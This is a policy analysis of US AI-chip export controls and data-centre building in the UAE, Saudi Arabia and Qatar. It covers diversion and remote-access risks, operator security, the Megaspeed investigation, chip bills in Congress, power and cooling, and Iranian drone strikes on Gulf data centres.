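The most familiar risk is smuggling, in which someone diverts chips on the way to an approved data centre, or removes them after delivery, and resells them. Large installations are fairly easy to check. Nvidia sells the GB300 mainly in racks that hold 72 chips and weigh more than a tonne, so the 35,000 chips that Commerce approved for G42 in 2025 would fill about 490 racks, which an inspector could count in a day. Small consignments that pass through traders are harder to track. BIS acknowledged in the Federal Register that smuggling networks could exploit the UAE's transport links and new trade status, and wrote that it works with Emirati authorities to prevent this.

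A barred customer can rent computing power over the internet, perhaps through a subsidiary or a reseller, while the chips stay where BIS expects them to be. Remote access is now one of the easiest ways around the chip controls, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). To stop barred customers from doing this, the operator has to know who its customers are and what they run, and an inspector has to see the operator's records as well as its hardware.

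A thief could also copy a model's weights and run the model elsewhere. The weights of even a very large model fit on a few hard drives. The risk grows if American developers run their best models in Gulf data centres.

Another risk is that the UAE or Saudi Arabia moves closer to China and orders its national AI company to share computing power with Chinese firms. Guards and customer checks would do little to prevent this, because the state controls them. The US could then stop further shipments. That threat is a deterrent because chips become outdated quickly and the buyer will want the next generation, but stopping shipments would not recover the chips already installed.

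### What operators do after delivery

G42 has disclosed more about its precautions than Humain or Qai. It runs American chips in what it calls the Regulated Technology Environment, a secured part of its data centres. By October 2024 its cloud company, Core42, had spent eight to twelve months and a good deal of money preparing for US compliance rules, Talal Al Kaissi told The National (2024). Together, Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) and Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* give a fair idea of the daily work:

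1. Guards and locked areas restrict entry. G42 screens workers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work in its data centres.
2. Engineers keep the AI computers physically separate from cameras and cooling equipment, so that an attacker who gets into an air-conditioning controller cannot reach the servers from there. G42 also uses only Western-made hardware, to avoid hidden Chinese access.
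3. Staff screen each customer before renting out any computing power. A proper know-your-customer check has to establish who owns the customer's parent company and what the customer plans to do.
4. Sensors and software track activity inside the data centre in real time. An unusual change in computing load might mean that a customer is training a model large enough to raise security concerns.
5. The operator logs access and use, so that it can report to BIS and investigate afterwards.

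Some of these measures are less strict than they sound. G42's encryption, which Semafor calls "military-level", meets FIPS 140-2, a general US federal standard that many commercial products also meet. The environment follows the "principles" of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, but this is a looser claim than an independent certificate. G42 says the environment was approved under Commerce and BIS guidelines, but the company's announcement is not a published assessment by either body.

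In February 2026 G42 announced a further "assurance framework". G42 says it is meant to verify where the chips are and who physically controls them, and to give continuous information about how they are used. The company also plans to track computing use cryptographically. In principle, each machine could sign its own usage records, so that later changes could be detected. This would help against smuggling and careless record-keeping, but less against a Chinese customer using a convincing shell company, because accurate usage records would still be under the shell company's name.

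### Published and secret conditions

The general law is public, and it still binds companies on the UAE's approved list. Morgan Lewis says they remain liable for helping with a violation or conspiring in one, and for dealing with controlled goods while "knowing" that a violation has happened or is about to happen. Under the regulations, knowing includes being aware of a high probability of a violation, so a data-centre manager who ignores an obviously suspicious customer cannot use not having asked as a defence.

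The security conditions for individual Gulf deals are mostly secret:

| Rule or deal | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | A binding agreement exists, with audit rights for Microsoft | Its full terms and any audit results |
| Approvals for G42 and Humain, 2025 | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" | The requirements themselves |
| UAE approved list, July 2026 | The full rule, which has no security conditions for the chips | How BIS checks on listed companies |
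| Qatar deal, November 2026 | It covers physical access, remote access and know-your-customer checks | The detailed terms and how often inspectors will visit |

The U.S. Department of Commerce has promised that BIS will monitor Qatar's compliance "on an ongoing basis", but has not described how. It also said the Qatari requirements are similar to those in earlier deals in the region, which suggests that the 2025 conditions covered the same three subjects.

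BIS has published fuller criteria for data centres seeking validated end user status. Applicants must have a record of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards, or a credible plan to meet them, and no ties to certain military and intelligence bodies. These criteria show what BIS has considered reasonable. But they refer to a list of countries that the diffusion rule introduced, so an operator should check which parts still apply after that rule's removal in November 2026.

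Some secrecy is reasonable, since revealing where the cameras are or what sets off an alarm could help a thief. That does not explain why the government also withholds the number of inspections, the definition of a barred customer and the penalty for a late report. The Middle East Institute, which supports the exports, has asked the Commerce Department to publicise the requirements so that other Gulf companies know what to prepare for.

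### G42's break with China

G42 once worked closely with Chinese companies, including Huawei, the telecoms and chip company under heavy US sanctions. In 2024 American lawmakers objected to G42's dealings with Chinese firms, some linked to the military, and to its past ties with DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity firm that had been under investigation for espionage (GIXtools' *US approves export of AI chips to UAE amid Microsoft-G42 partnership* summarises their letter). According to Semafor, G42 had already cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023, in effect choosing to rely on the American alliance.

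Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. In return, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, G42 removed its Huawei equipment, moved work onto Microsoft's cloud and let Microsoft audit how it used American technology. Microsoft said the deal was backed by a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments, the first of its kind. This was an unusual way to enforce export policy, because Washington was relying partly on Microsoft to monitor a company in which Microsoft had just bought a stake. Microsoft has a strong reason to avoid a scandal, but its investment also gives it a financial reason to overlook misuse.

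Doubts remained after the agreement. In October 2025 the US Commerce Department approved chips for American companies in the UAE but not for G42, although G42 argued that its precautions already exceeded the licence conditions. The department approved chips for G42 the following month. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture" that American officials could use to confirm that nobody was using G42's computers in breach of export rules. Helberg praised this as a voluntary pilot that other large companies might follow (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). However, a company can drop a voluntary measure more easily than one that its licence requires.

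Researchers from CSIS, a Washington think tank, toured a G42 data centre for their study *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*. G42 and Microsoft told them that its security matched normal American commercial practice, and they found nothing to contradict this. But they asked whether commercial security in the UAE or the United States would be enough against state-backed attackers as AI becomes more capable. A guided tour is also weak evidence about remote customers, who would not be in the building.

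G42's break with China covered companies and equipment but not software. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence worked with G42 on K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's freely available Qwen. K2 Think runs on hardware from the American company Cerebras, and *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* found no evident contractual barrier to using a Chinese model on this hardware. Using a downloaded Chinese model does not by itself give Alibaba access to the chips, but it does show that the UAE has kept some freedom to choose its technology.

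### Humain, Qai and their Chinese ties

Saudi Arabia has not made a similar break with Chinese suppliers. Huawei still supplies part of the 5G network of STC, the kingdom's largest telecoms company, even though the United States has pressed the kingdom about it since 2019. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that Humain's chips came with security and reporting requirements, but without the kind of separation from Chinese suppliers that Microsoft required of G42. It suggests that the United States may find it politically harder to demand this of Saudi Arabia because the relationship is so large.

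Huawei antennas in Riyadh matter more as a sign of Saudi Arabia's political alignment than as a way to divert data or chips. The Public Investment Fund is the main owner of both STC and Humain, so the same state fund is buying American chips through Humain and keeping Chinese equipment in STC's network. The antennas do not give China control of a Humain data centre, because strong encryption protects data that crosses a phone network, and a phone network cannot be used to remove servers.

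Qatar's published commitments cover access and customers, and the US Commerce Department's announcement contains no condition on Chinese suppliers. American companies will operate most of Qatar's chips, and US authorities can prosecute those companies at home. Qai, which will run the rest, is only a year old, so it has neither a history like G42's to overcome nor a long record of compliance.

### Chinese companies outside China

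Some American officials have worried that Chinese firms were buying powerful servers through overseas subsidiaries. According to a legal note on Mondaq, BIS's guidance of May 2026 restated a November 2023 rule that applies the licence requirement to such subsidiaries.

An exporter must therefore trace a Gulf customer's ownership to its ultimate parent company. If a data-centre company in Dubai belongs to a holding company in Singapore whose own parent is in Shenzhen, the Dubai company needs a licence to receive the chips, regardless of its local address or workforce.

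Under a BIS exception, genuine data centres that already had such chips and otherwise followed the rules may keep using, storing and servicing them until further notice. This spared ordinary customers a sudden shutdown, but it also let some companies keep computing power that they could not get a licence for today. BIS also reminded companies how to report their own past violations, which may signal stricter enforcement, according to the Mondaq note.

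The May guidance covers who receives chips, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 covers who rents them. A Gulf operator that wants more American chips now has a commercial reason to keep out tenants with Chinese parent companies, or at least to find out whether it has any such tenants.

### The argument over selling to the Gulf

Supporters of the sales, including the Middle East Institute, argue that leadership in AI depends on total computing power, and that the United States needs partners abroad to build more of it than China can. The Gulf has money and energy, and it wants American equipment. Refusing to sell would not remove Gulf demand, and China is improving its own chips and expanding its cloud companies abroad. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that the period in which Washington can set the terms may be closing faster than its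 institutions can adapt.

Selling chips also gives Washington influence over buyers. G42 removed Huawei's equipment because it wanted American chips. Once a data centre depends on Nvidia's hardware and software, changing suppliers is expensive, and an operator that breaks the rules risks losing the next delivery. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), which announced the July rule, cited the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion.

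Critics reply that Washington is giving away a scarce strategic asset to states that also deal with its rivals. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) notes that the July rule lets G42 buy chips without the security conditions that Commerce attached to earlier shipments. It finds no new security commitments from the UAE and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. It also argues that theft of model weights is now harder to prevent, because the US government has less legal authority and less information about what happens in Emirati data centres. According to The Edge Singapore, other critics have complained that American data centres need the same chips, which are already in short supply.

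The November rule restored a limit on Chinese customers' remote access, and the limit applies to listed Emirati companies too. Just Security had written in July that Chinese customers would face fewer limits, because the earlier ones were conditions of licences that no longer applied. The new limit depends on what the exporter knows and covers only large amounts of computing, so a well-disguised customer could still gain access. The rule also doesn't address guards, inspections or model weights, so the criticism on those points still stands.

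Supporters and critics of American chip sales disagree most about what keeps a Gulf state loyal. G42's history favours the supporters, but the company made its biggest concessions while Washington was still withholding chips. Licence-free access weakens that pressure, although the April 2027 deadline for G42 preserves some of it. Saudi Arabia's case favours the critics, since Humain got its approval while STC kept Huawei as a supplier. American sales can push Chinese suppliers out, but only when the US government or an American investor makes that a condition.

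### Senator Warren and MGX

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected to BIS's promise to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX. She wanted Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, to testify about the July rule and the dangers it might pose to national security. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that MGX had used USD1, a digital currency issued by the Trump family's company World Liberty Financial, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Issuers of such currencies can earn interest on the money that backs them, so a $2 billion transaction may be valuable to the issuer.

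The administration's published reasons for the rule, such as Emirati help against Iran and the promise to prevent diversion, are reasons to favour the UAE as a whole. Neither the rule nor BIS's press release gives a reason for singling out MGX.

Helberg had answered a related accusation in February, when Democrats raised the purchase of 49% of World Liberty Financial by a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun, who chairs G42. He rejected the implication that the UAE had bought access to technology it could not otherwise get, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips. He added that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough checks, G42's ties to China had been severed. TNW, which reported the exchange, noted that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

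Helberg's answer is somewhat convincing for the policy as a whole, since Qatar also got a large deal. It is less convincing for MGX, because a general wish to export chips does not explain a promise to one named investment firm. Still, the sequence of events does not prove there was a bargain. BIS could settle much of the question by publishing its reasons.

### Megaspeed and BIS's ability to enforce

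The best-known recent diversion case involves Megaspeed, a computing company in Singapore that has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024. The Justice Department is reportedly investigating whether the company diverted chips to China, according to a letter from members of Congress that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published on 11 November. The letter also cites reports that the Commerce Department had begun its own inquiry, which officials passed to the Justice Department and altered after Nvidia's representatives had been in contact with Commerce. No court has ruled on these allegations.

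Some of the sharpest criticism has come from the president's own party. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had warned Lutnick about Megaspeed in October 2025, and that Lutnick and his deputies had ignored his letters for more than a year (Faisal, *Top Republican Senator Says Lutnick Ignored His Warnings on AI Chips*, 2026). President Trump said he still supported Lutnick. Among Democrats, Warren had demanded Commerce's enforcement records in July (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026), and Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of failing to enforce its own controls (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Tells Lutnick*, 2026).

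The Megaspeed case is more relevant to American enforcement than to the Gulf. If the allegations are right, chip shipments continued even though officials had a named suspect and a warning from a senior senator. That would weaken any assurance that depends on BIS noticing a problem and acting on it, including the promise to monitor Qatar.

There is little evidence about diversion from the Gulf itself. Just Security's hostile account of the July rule cites no case of chips leaving an Emirati data centre for China. Supporters of the rule can fairly point to that, but G42 had received only a "first batch" of the chips approved in 2025 before July 2026, so there was not much to divert. The absence of known cases will be stronger evidence if it continues for a few years with hundreds of thousands of chips in place.

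BIS's capacity to inspect is just as hard to judge, because the July rule does not give the number of BIS officers in the UAE or of data centres they have visited. Burga argued in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that weak oversight had left BIS with little alternative to broad bans, and proposed easier exports for chips with features that make them hard to smuggle or misuse. The UAE has received easier exports, but the July rule did not require those features.

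### The chip bills in Congress

Congress may soon require them. As of 5 December 2026, none of the three main chip bills (the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act) is law, but leaders plan to attach chip-export measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The Megaspeed affair then gave supporters of the chip bills new arguments, and they pressed to include all three (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*).

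Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, publicly backed stricter chip measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval leaders needed to attach three export-control bills to the defense bill, and that they expected to release the combined text within days. Both chambers must still pass the final text, and the president must sign it.

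The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series, which includes the GB300, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would not stop sales to the Gulf, but it might make Gulf computing more attractive to Chinese customers, who would have fewer legal ways to get the same computing power at home. The MATCH Act matters little to Gulf buyers because it is mainly about chipmaking machines and getting allied countries to match American controls on them.

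The Chip Security Act would affect them most. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give Commerce a year to require a security mechanism for covered chips exported to any foreign country. The mechanism must help show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It could be software that checks the chip's location or regular audits at the approved site. Because that text has no exemption for licence-free shipments, it would legally require verification of G42's chips, which the July rule did not.

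*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, identifies a real weakness in that version. It calls for "periodic" audits, which an operator could anticipate and prepare for more easily than surprise visits, and Commerce could choose location checks and do no audits at all. Location checks would also do nothing about the rental problem, since a chip in Abu Dhabi would still report its location correctly while a Chinese company used it from Shenzhen.

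## Building, powering and defending the data centres

The Gulf has announced far more data centres than it has finished. By early December 2026, builders had completed the first 200 megawatts of Abu Dhabi's giant AI campus, but that part was not yet running. In Saudi Arabia, Humain was running some computers for customers, while Qatar's Qai was installing its first chips in another company's data centre.

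A project goes through six stages, which often overlap:

1. The developer secures land, ideally near a high-voltage line and a fibre route. Gulf rulers control most of the suitable land, so this is usually quick.
2. A grid company builds substations and transmission lines, or the developer installs its own turbines. This can take longer than the building itself.
3. Owners and lenders put up the money. Private lenders usually want to see a tenant first, because the rent repays the loan.
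4. The operator buys the chips, for which it or its supplier may need American permission.
5. Customers sign up. A preliminary agreement only reserves space, while a lease obliges the customer to pay.
6. Engineers commission the site, which means testing its power, cooling and backup systems under load, and then start the customers' work.

Companies tend to quote the capacity they hope to reach at the last stage, even when they are announcing progress at the first.

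### The Abu Dhabi campus

The largest plan is the UAE-US AI Campus. In May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as a 5-gigawatt site, with G42 leading a group of American partners. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster that G42 has been building since 2025 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank.

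The partners in Stargate UAE promised its first 200 megawatts for 2026, and in June they still expected this phase to be operating before the end of the year (TradeArabia, *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*). On 8 December the data-centre operator Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings for those 200 megawatts (Nagraj 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). The buildings are only now entering commissioning (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*), so they are not yet running. If they start a few weeks late, that would still be fast for a project of this size.

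Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data centre in Ajman, one of the smaller emirates.

The other four gigawatts are much less certain. Talal Al Kaissi of G42 said the company was "in deep discussions" about them with other big American cloud companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. Since then, the war with Iran has made it doubtful that this capacity will be built in the same place as the first gigawatt, or even above ground.

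### Humain's overlapping deals

Humain plans 3 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), and has talked of more than 6 gigawatts in the longer term. Its deals are hard to add up because they cover some of the same machines.

In May 2025 Nvidia announced that Humain would build up to 500 megawatts of data centre capacity over five years, beginning with 18,000 GB300 chips. That November, Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt Saudi data centre for xAI, to be built with Humain using Nvidia chips. Both plans include the same first 18,000 GB300s, so together they total less than a gigawatt. On the day of Musk's announcement, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. According to Hancock, the US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 a few hours later.

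Humain also has a $10 billion agreement with Nvidia's main rival, AMD, for 500 megawatts within five years, and a partnership with the chip maker Qualcomm, according to Fortune (2025). The AMD deal is further along than most, and in Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026), AMD, Cisco and Humain report that systems using AMD's MI355X chips are already serving customers. They plan up to 250 megawatts more from 2027 and up to a gigawatt in total by 2030.

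Humain's biggest building site is at Oxagon, the industrial port of NEOM on the Red Sea. Humain and the developer DataVolt have begun work there on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5 gigawatts, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In October 2026 Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, agreed to take up to 50 of those 100 megawatts (Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*). The agreement is preliminary, so Nebius can still withdraw. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the expected start of phased operations, and 360 megawatts rather than 1.5 gigawatts as the planned total. The smaller figure may cover only the early phases, and it is the safer one to plan around.

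The newest Nvidia deal, also from October, is for up to 84 megawatts of capacity and about 27,000 chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) notes that Humain's announcement gave no contract value. Deliveries are supposed to begin in the last quarter of 2026 with Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the GB300, and continue in 2027 with the next generation, Vera Rubin.

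Foreign companies are also building in Saudi Arabia. Amazon's cloud project there was ready to launch in 2026, according to *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026).

### One loan for chips, another for the grid

On 8 November 2026 Humain signed two loans worth up to $667 million with the National Infrastructure Fund, a Saudi state lender. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) gives the split:

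| | Chip loan | Grid loan |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximum** | $293.3 million | $373.3 million |
| **Pays for** | AI chips | Substations, transmission lines and grid connections |
| **Capacity covered** | About 25 megawatts | Up to 1,000 megawatts |
| **Loan per megawatt** | About $11.7 million | About $0.37 million |

Per megawatt, Humain is borrowing more than 30 times as much for chips as for the grid. The loans may not cover the full cost of either, but the gap is large enough to explain why a borrower would finance the two separately. Chips lose most of their value within a few years, so the lender needs its money back quickly. A substation lasts for decades and can serve any future tenant, whatever brand of chip it uses.

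Nexithon Technologies interprets the larger grid loan as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips. That may be right, but construction costs could also explain it. Building one large substation is cheaper than enlarging a small one several times, so a developer with serious plans would build the grid connection early in any case. Humain risks having to repay a loan for a connection it barely uses if the tenants never come.

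The loans are part of a January 2026 framework that outlined up to $1.2 billion for 250 megawatts of capacity. They account for more than half of that money but fund chips for only a tenth of the capacity.

We also can't learn much from them about how outside investors see Humain, because the Saudi state is on both sides. The Public Investment Fund owns 51% of Humain, and Aramco recently took the other 49% in a transaction that brings 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) for future investment. A better test is Humain's attempt to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, which Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September.

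### Qatar rents at home and invests in Britain

Qai has taken the quickest route to a working data centre by using another company's. In October 2026 it agreed to install its first chips in a building owned by MEEZA, a Qatari data-centre company, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026). The companies did not announce the number of chips or megawatts.

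A company that rents data centre space can install only the chips that the building can power and cool. Qai's chief operating officer, Saad Sabah al-Kuwari, touched on this drawback while praising MEEZA, saying Qai was able to install the most advanced chips "compatible with the data centre infrastructure". A rack of 72 GB300s draws well over 100 kilowatts, many times what an ordinary server rack draws, and older buildings often cannot deliver that much power to one spot or remove the heat.

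Qai's joint venture with Brookfield is investing in a data centre of more than a gigawatt at Drax, a large wood-burning power station in northern England (MEED's *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project* (2026)). A power station suits a data centre because it already has a high-capacity grid connection. The project may earn Qatar an income and is far from Iran, but it adds no computing power inside Qatar.

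| Project | Announced capacity | Known finance | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW (May 2025) | $30 billion project cost | 200 MW built, now in commissioning |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | 4 GW (May 2025) | – | Under redesign |
| Khazna, Ajman | 100 MW | – | Close to delivery |
| Humain and Nvidia | 500 MW (May 2025); 84 MW (October 2026) | – | Newest deliveries due from late 2026 |
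| Humain and xAI | 500 MW (November 2025) | – | Announced |
| Humain and AMD | 500 MW (2025); up to 1 GW by 2030 | $10 billion deal | Some systems serving customers |
| Humain and DataVolt, Oxagon | 360 MW or 1.5 GW | – | First 100 MW under construction; 50 MW reserved |
| Qai and MEEZA | No figure (October 2026) | – | First installation |
| Qai and Brookfield, Drax | More than 1 GW (November 2026) | Part of a $20 billion venture | Capital promised |

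### How much power the chips need

Humain's October deal gives a rough way to convert chip counts into megawatts. Dividing the deal's 84,000 kilowatts by its 27,000 chips gives about 3.1 kilowatts per chip. The table below also shows the result at 2 kilowatts per chip, a rough figure for the GB300 alone.

| Chips | At 3.1 kW each | At 2 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 (Humain's 2025 approval) | 109 MW | 70 MW |
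| 100,000 (Qai's ceiling) | 310 MW | 200 MW |
| 300,000 (Qatar's whole ceiling) | 930 MW | 600 MW |
| 600,000 (Humain's stated plan) | 1,860 MW | 1,200 MW |

At Humain's ratio, the chips that Washington has approved for the company would use about a quarter of the 440 megawatts now running in all Saudi data centres, including those not used for AI. Qatar, which has less than a tenth of Saudi Arabia's population, would need more than twice the Saudi total to reach its ceiling by the end of 2028. That is four or five times the capacity of the two finished halls in Abu Dhabi. The ceiling will probably not limit Qatar for some time, because a shortage of powered buildings is more likely to do so first.

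The ratio is only a guide. Humain's 27,000 chips belong to two generations, and newer chips generally draw more power and do more work. The 84 megawatts may cover only the computers, or may also include cooling and spare capacity. Nvidia's May 2025 plan was for "several hundred thousand" chips in 500 megawatts of data centres. If that means 300,000 chips, each would get just 1.7 kilowatts.

The October deal would probably take Humain over the 35,000 chips that its American approval allows. The deal's 27,000 chips are below that number on their own, but the 18,000 chips of the first phase presumably count against the limit too, which would bring the total to 45,000. Allowing for the greater computing power of the Vera Rubin chips would put the total further over.

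### Finding a gigawatt in the desert

*UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the Abu Dhabi campus, at full size, could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. A legal guide, Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026), ranks data centres among the largest single loads ever connected to the Emirati and Saudi grids. The Gulf's cheap, plentiful electricity is therefore an advantage for the first gigawatt or two, but expansion beyond that will require new power stations.

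Abu Dhabi's state utilities announced an AED 36 billion ($9.8 billion) power programme in April 2025, according to MEED's *AI accelerates UAE power generation projects sector* (2025). It includes a 1-gigawatt gas plant at Al Dhafra, new transmission lines, and a 5.2-gigawatt solar farm with 19 gigawatt-hours of battery storage.

The solar project should supply 1 gigawatt around the clock. To power a data centre this way, a developer has to install solar capacity equal to about five times the power the data centre uses. A steady gigawatt adds up to 24 gigawatt-hours a day. Panels in the Gulf produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so the project's 5.2 gigawatts of panels yield roughly 31 gigawatt-hours a day, which leaves a margin for losses and dusty days. The batteries can deliver a gigawatt for 19 hours, long enough to last from late afternoon until the sun is high again.

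Gas is simpler, and the 1-gigawatt Al Dhafra gas plant has its financing in place (Sustainability ME News' *TAQA, EWEC Reach Financial Close on 1 GW Al Dhafra Power Plant*). Aigazine, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes four gas turbines at the Stargate site with a combined usable output of about 1 gigawatt. These are probably part of the same plant, since the location and size match, so counting both would be a mistake.

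Hot weather cuts the four turbines' output by nearly a quarter, from a theoretical 1.3 gigawatts to about 1, because hot air is less dense and a turbine takes in less of it with each turn. The data centre also needs the most cooling in this weather.

Operators can cool a data centre mainly with water or with electricity. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a megawatt of computers cooled entirely this way would need about 36,000 litres a day. For 200 megawatts that is about 7 million litres, roughly the household use of 14,000 people at 500 litres each. Most of it would come from desalination plants on the coast, which are also exposed to attack. Operators can instead circulate the same water in sealed pipes and cool it with outside air. This uses very little water, but air at 50°C cannot cool the water to the 45°C or less that the chips need, so on the hottest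 days the operator has to run electric chillers.

### What the Iran war damaged

In early March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company. Amazon first said that "objects" had caused sparks and fire at one site in the UAE, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Within about a day it acknowledged that drones had "directly struck" two data centres there, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune (2026)). The strikes damaged the structures and cut the power supply, and the water used to put out the fires caused further damage.

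The damage spread beyond three buildings because of how companies back up their systems. Amazon divides each region into "availability zones", separate data centres that can stand in for one another. A customer who copies everything to a second zone can survive a fire or a power cut in the first. But TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes defeated the standard backup plans by knocking out two of the UAE's three zones at once. Engineers had designed the zones for accidents, which rarely happen in two places together, but an enemy can hit several zones on the same night.

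Amazon suspended billing and urged customers to move their work elsewhere. At the end of April, it expected repairs to take several more months. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that full recovery could take nearly half a year. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September.

Undersea cables are also vulnerable, although the well-documented damage from this war is to buildings. Cable cuts in the Red Sea in September 2025, before the war, slowed Microsoft's cloud traffic between Asia and Europe. Fighting can keep repair ships away from a break for weeks. Cable damage matters most for the UAE's ambition to sell computing abroad, because a data centre with a poor connection can still train a model but cannot serve distant customers well.

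Insurance got more expensive almost at once. By 1 April, war cover in the Gulf cost twenty times as much as before, according to Semafor's *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*. Developers need this cover because ordinary commercial policies exclude armed conflict. Semafor quotes an estimate that insurers had about $50 billion of war cover active in the whole Middle East. Stargate UAE alone is to cost $30 billion, so commercial insurers would struggle to cover it in full at any price, and the Emirati state will probably have to carry much of the risk.

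At least one developer, Pure Data Centre Group of London, paused all investment in Middle Eastern projects after an Iranian missile or drone damaged one of its sites (Developments Today's *Physical risk is intruding on the AI infrastructure boom*).

Iran has also made specific threats. Its Revolutionary Guard named the regional facilities of 18 American companies, including Microsoft and Google, as legitimate targets. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the Stargate site. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

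### Spreading out and going underground

The UAE is revising its plan for the campus after Iranian attacks, according to six people cited in the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). The first gigawatt is likely to go ahead on the original site, with some extra protection. The rest will probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are considering interceptors and jamming equipment against drones, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. They may put some buildings underground, and the most sensitive ones, such as those with military data, inside the mountains of Ras Al Khaimah or Fujairah.

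Stan (2026) remarks in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that these measures have more to do with military engineering than with the data-centre industry. They are not final. Reuters could not find out how close the government was to a new plan or what that plan would cost, and G42 said that work was "progressing as planned".

Dispersal would reduce what one strike could destroy, but it would somewhat slow the training of the largest models, because the chips constantly exchange data and long distances delay that exchange. Four gigawatts divided among ten sites would still leave 400 megawatts at each, twice what is now ready in Abu Dhabi and enough for more than 100,000 chips at Humain's ratio. Customers who only run finished models would hardly notice the difference.

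An attacker who cannot reach the servers in a buried data centre can still aim at its chillers or substation. All the electricity the site uses becomes heat, so the cooling equipment has to reach the open air, and the power lines have to come in from outside. Missile defence around the chillers and substation, and spare transformers in storage, may protect the service better than burying the servers.

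### Is the Gulf too exposed?

The argument that the Gulf is a risky place for data centres rests on more than the Amazon strikes. Gulf states marketed themselves as safe havens, and Daniel Benaim, a former US diplomat now at the Middle East Institute, calls the war an "economic earthquake" for them. Abu Dhabi is less than 300 kilometres from the Iranian coast. Cloud customers can choose Finland or Texas instead, and will ask why they should accept a risk that their insurers won't cover.

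Alexander argues that the Gulf keeps its advantages despite the war, above all its ability to decide quickly. Events since March partly support this. State-backed companies kept working on the Abu Dhabi campus, with measures to protect workers at the height of the war, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. They have finished the first two buildings. Humain has started work at Oxagon and found a possible tenant there.

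But most of the money in these examples comes from the Gulf states themselves. They want data centres for political as well as commercial reasons, and can keep building when a private company would stop. Pure Data Centre Group, which was spending its own money, paused, and Nebius has so far signed only a preliminary agreement. The clearest sign of outside confidence would be a foreign customer signing a large, binding lease under which it bears some of the loss if a missile hits the building.

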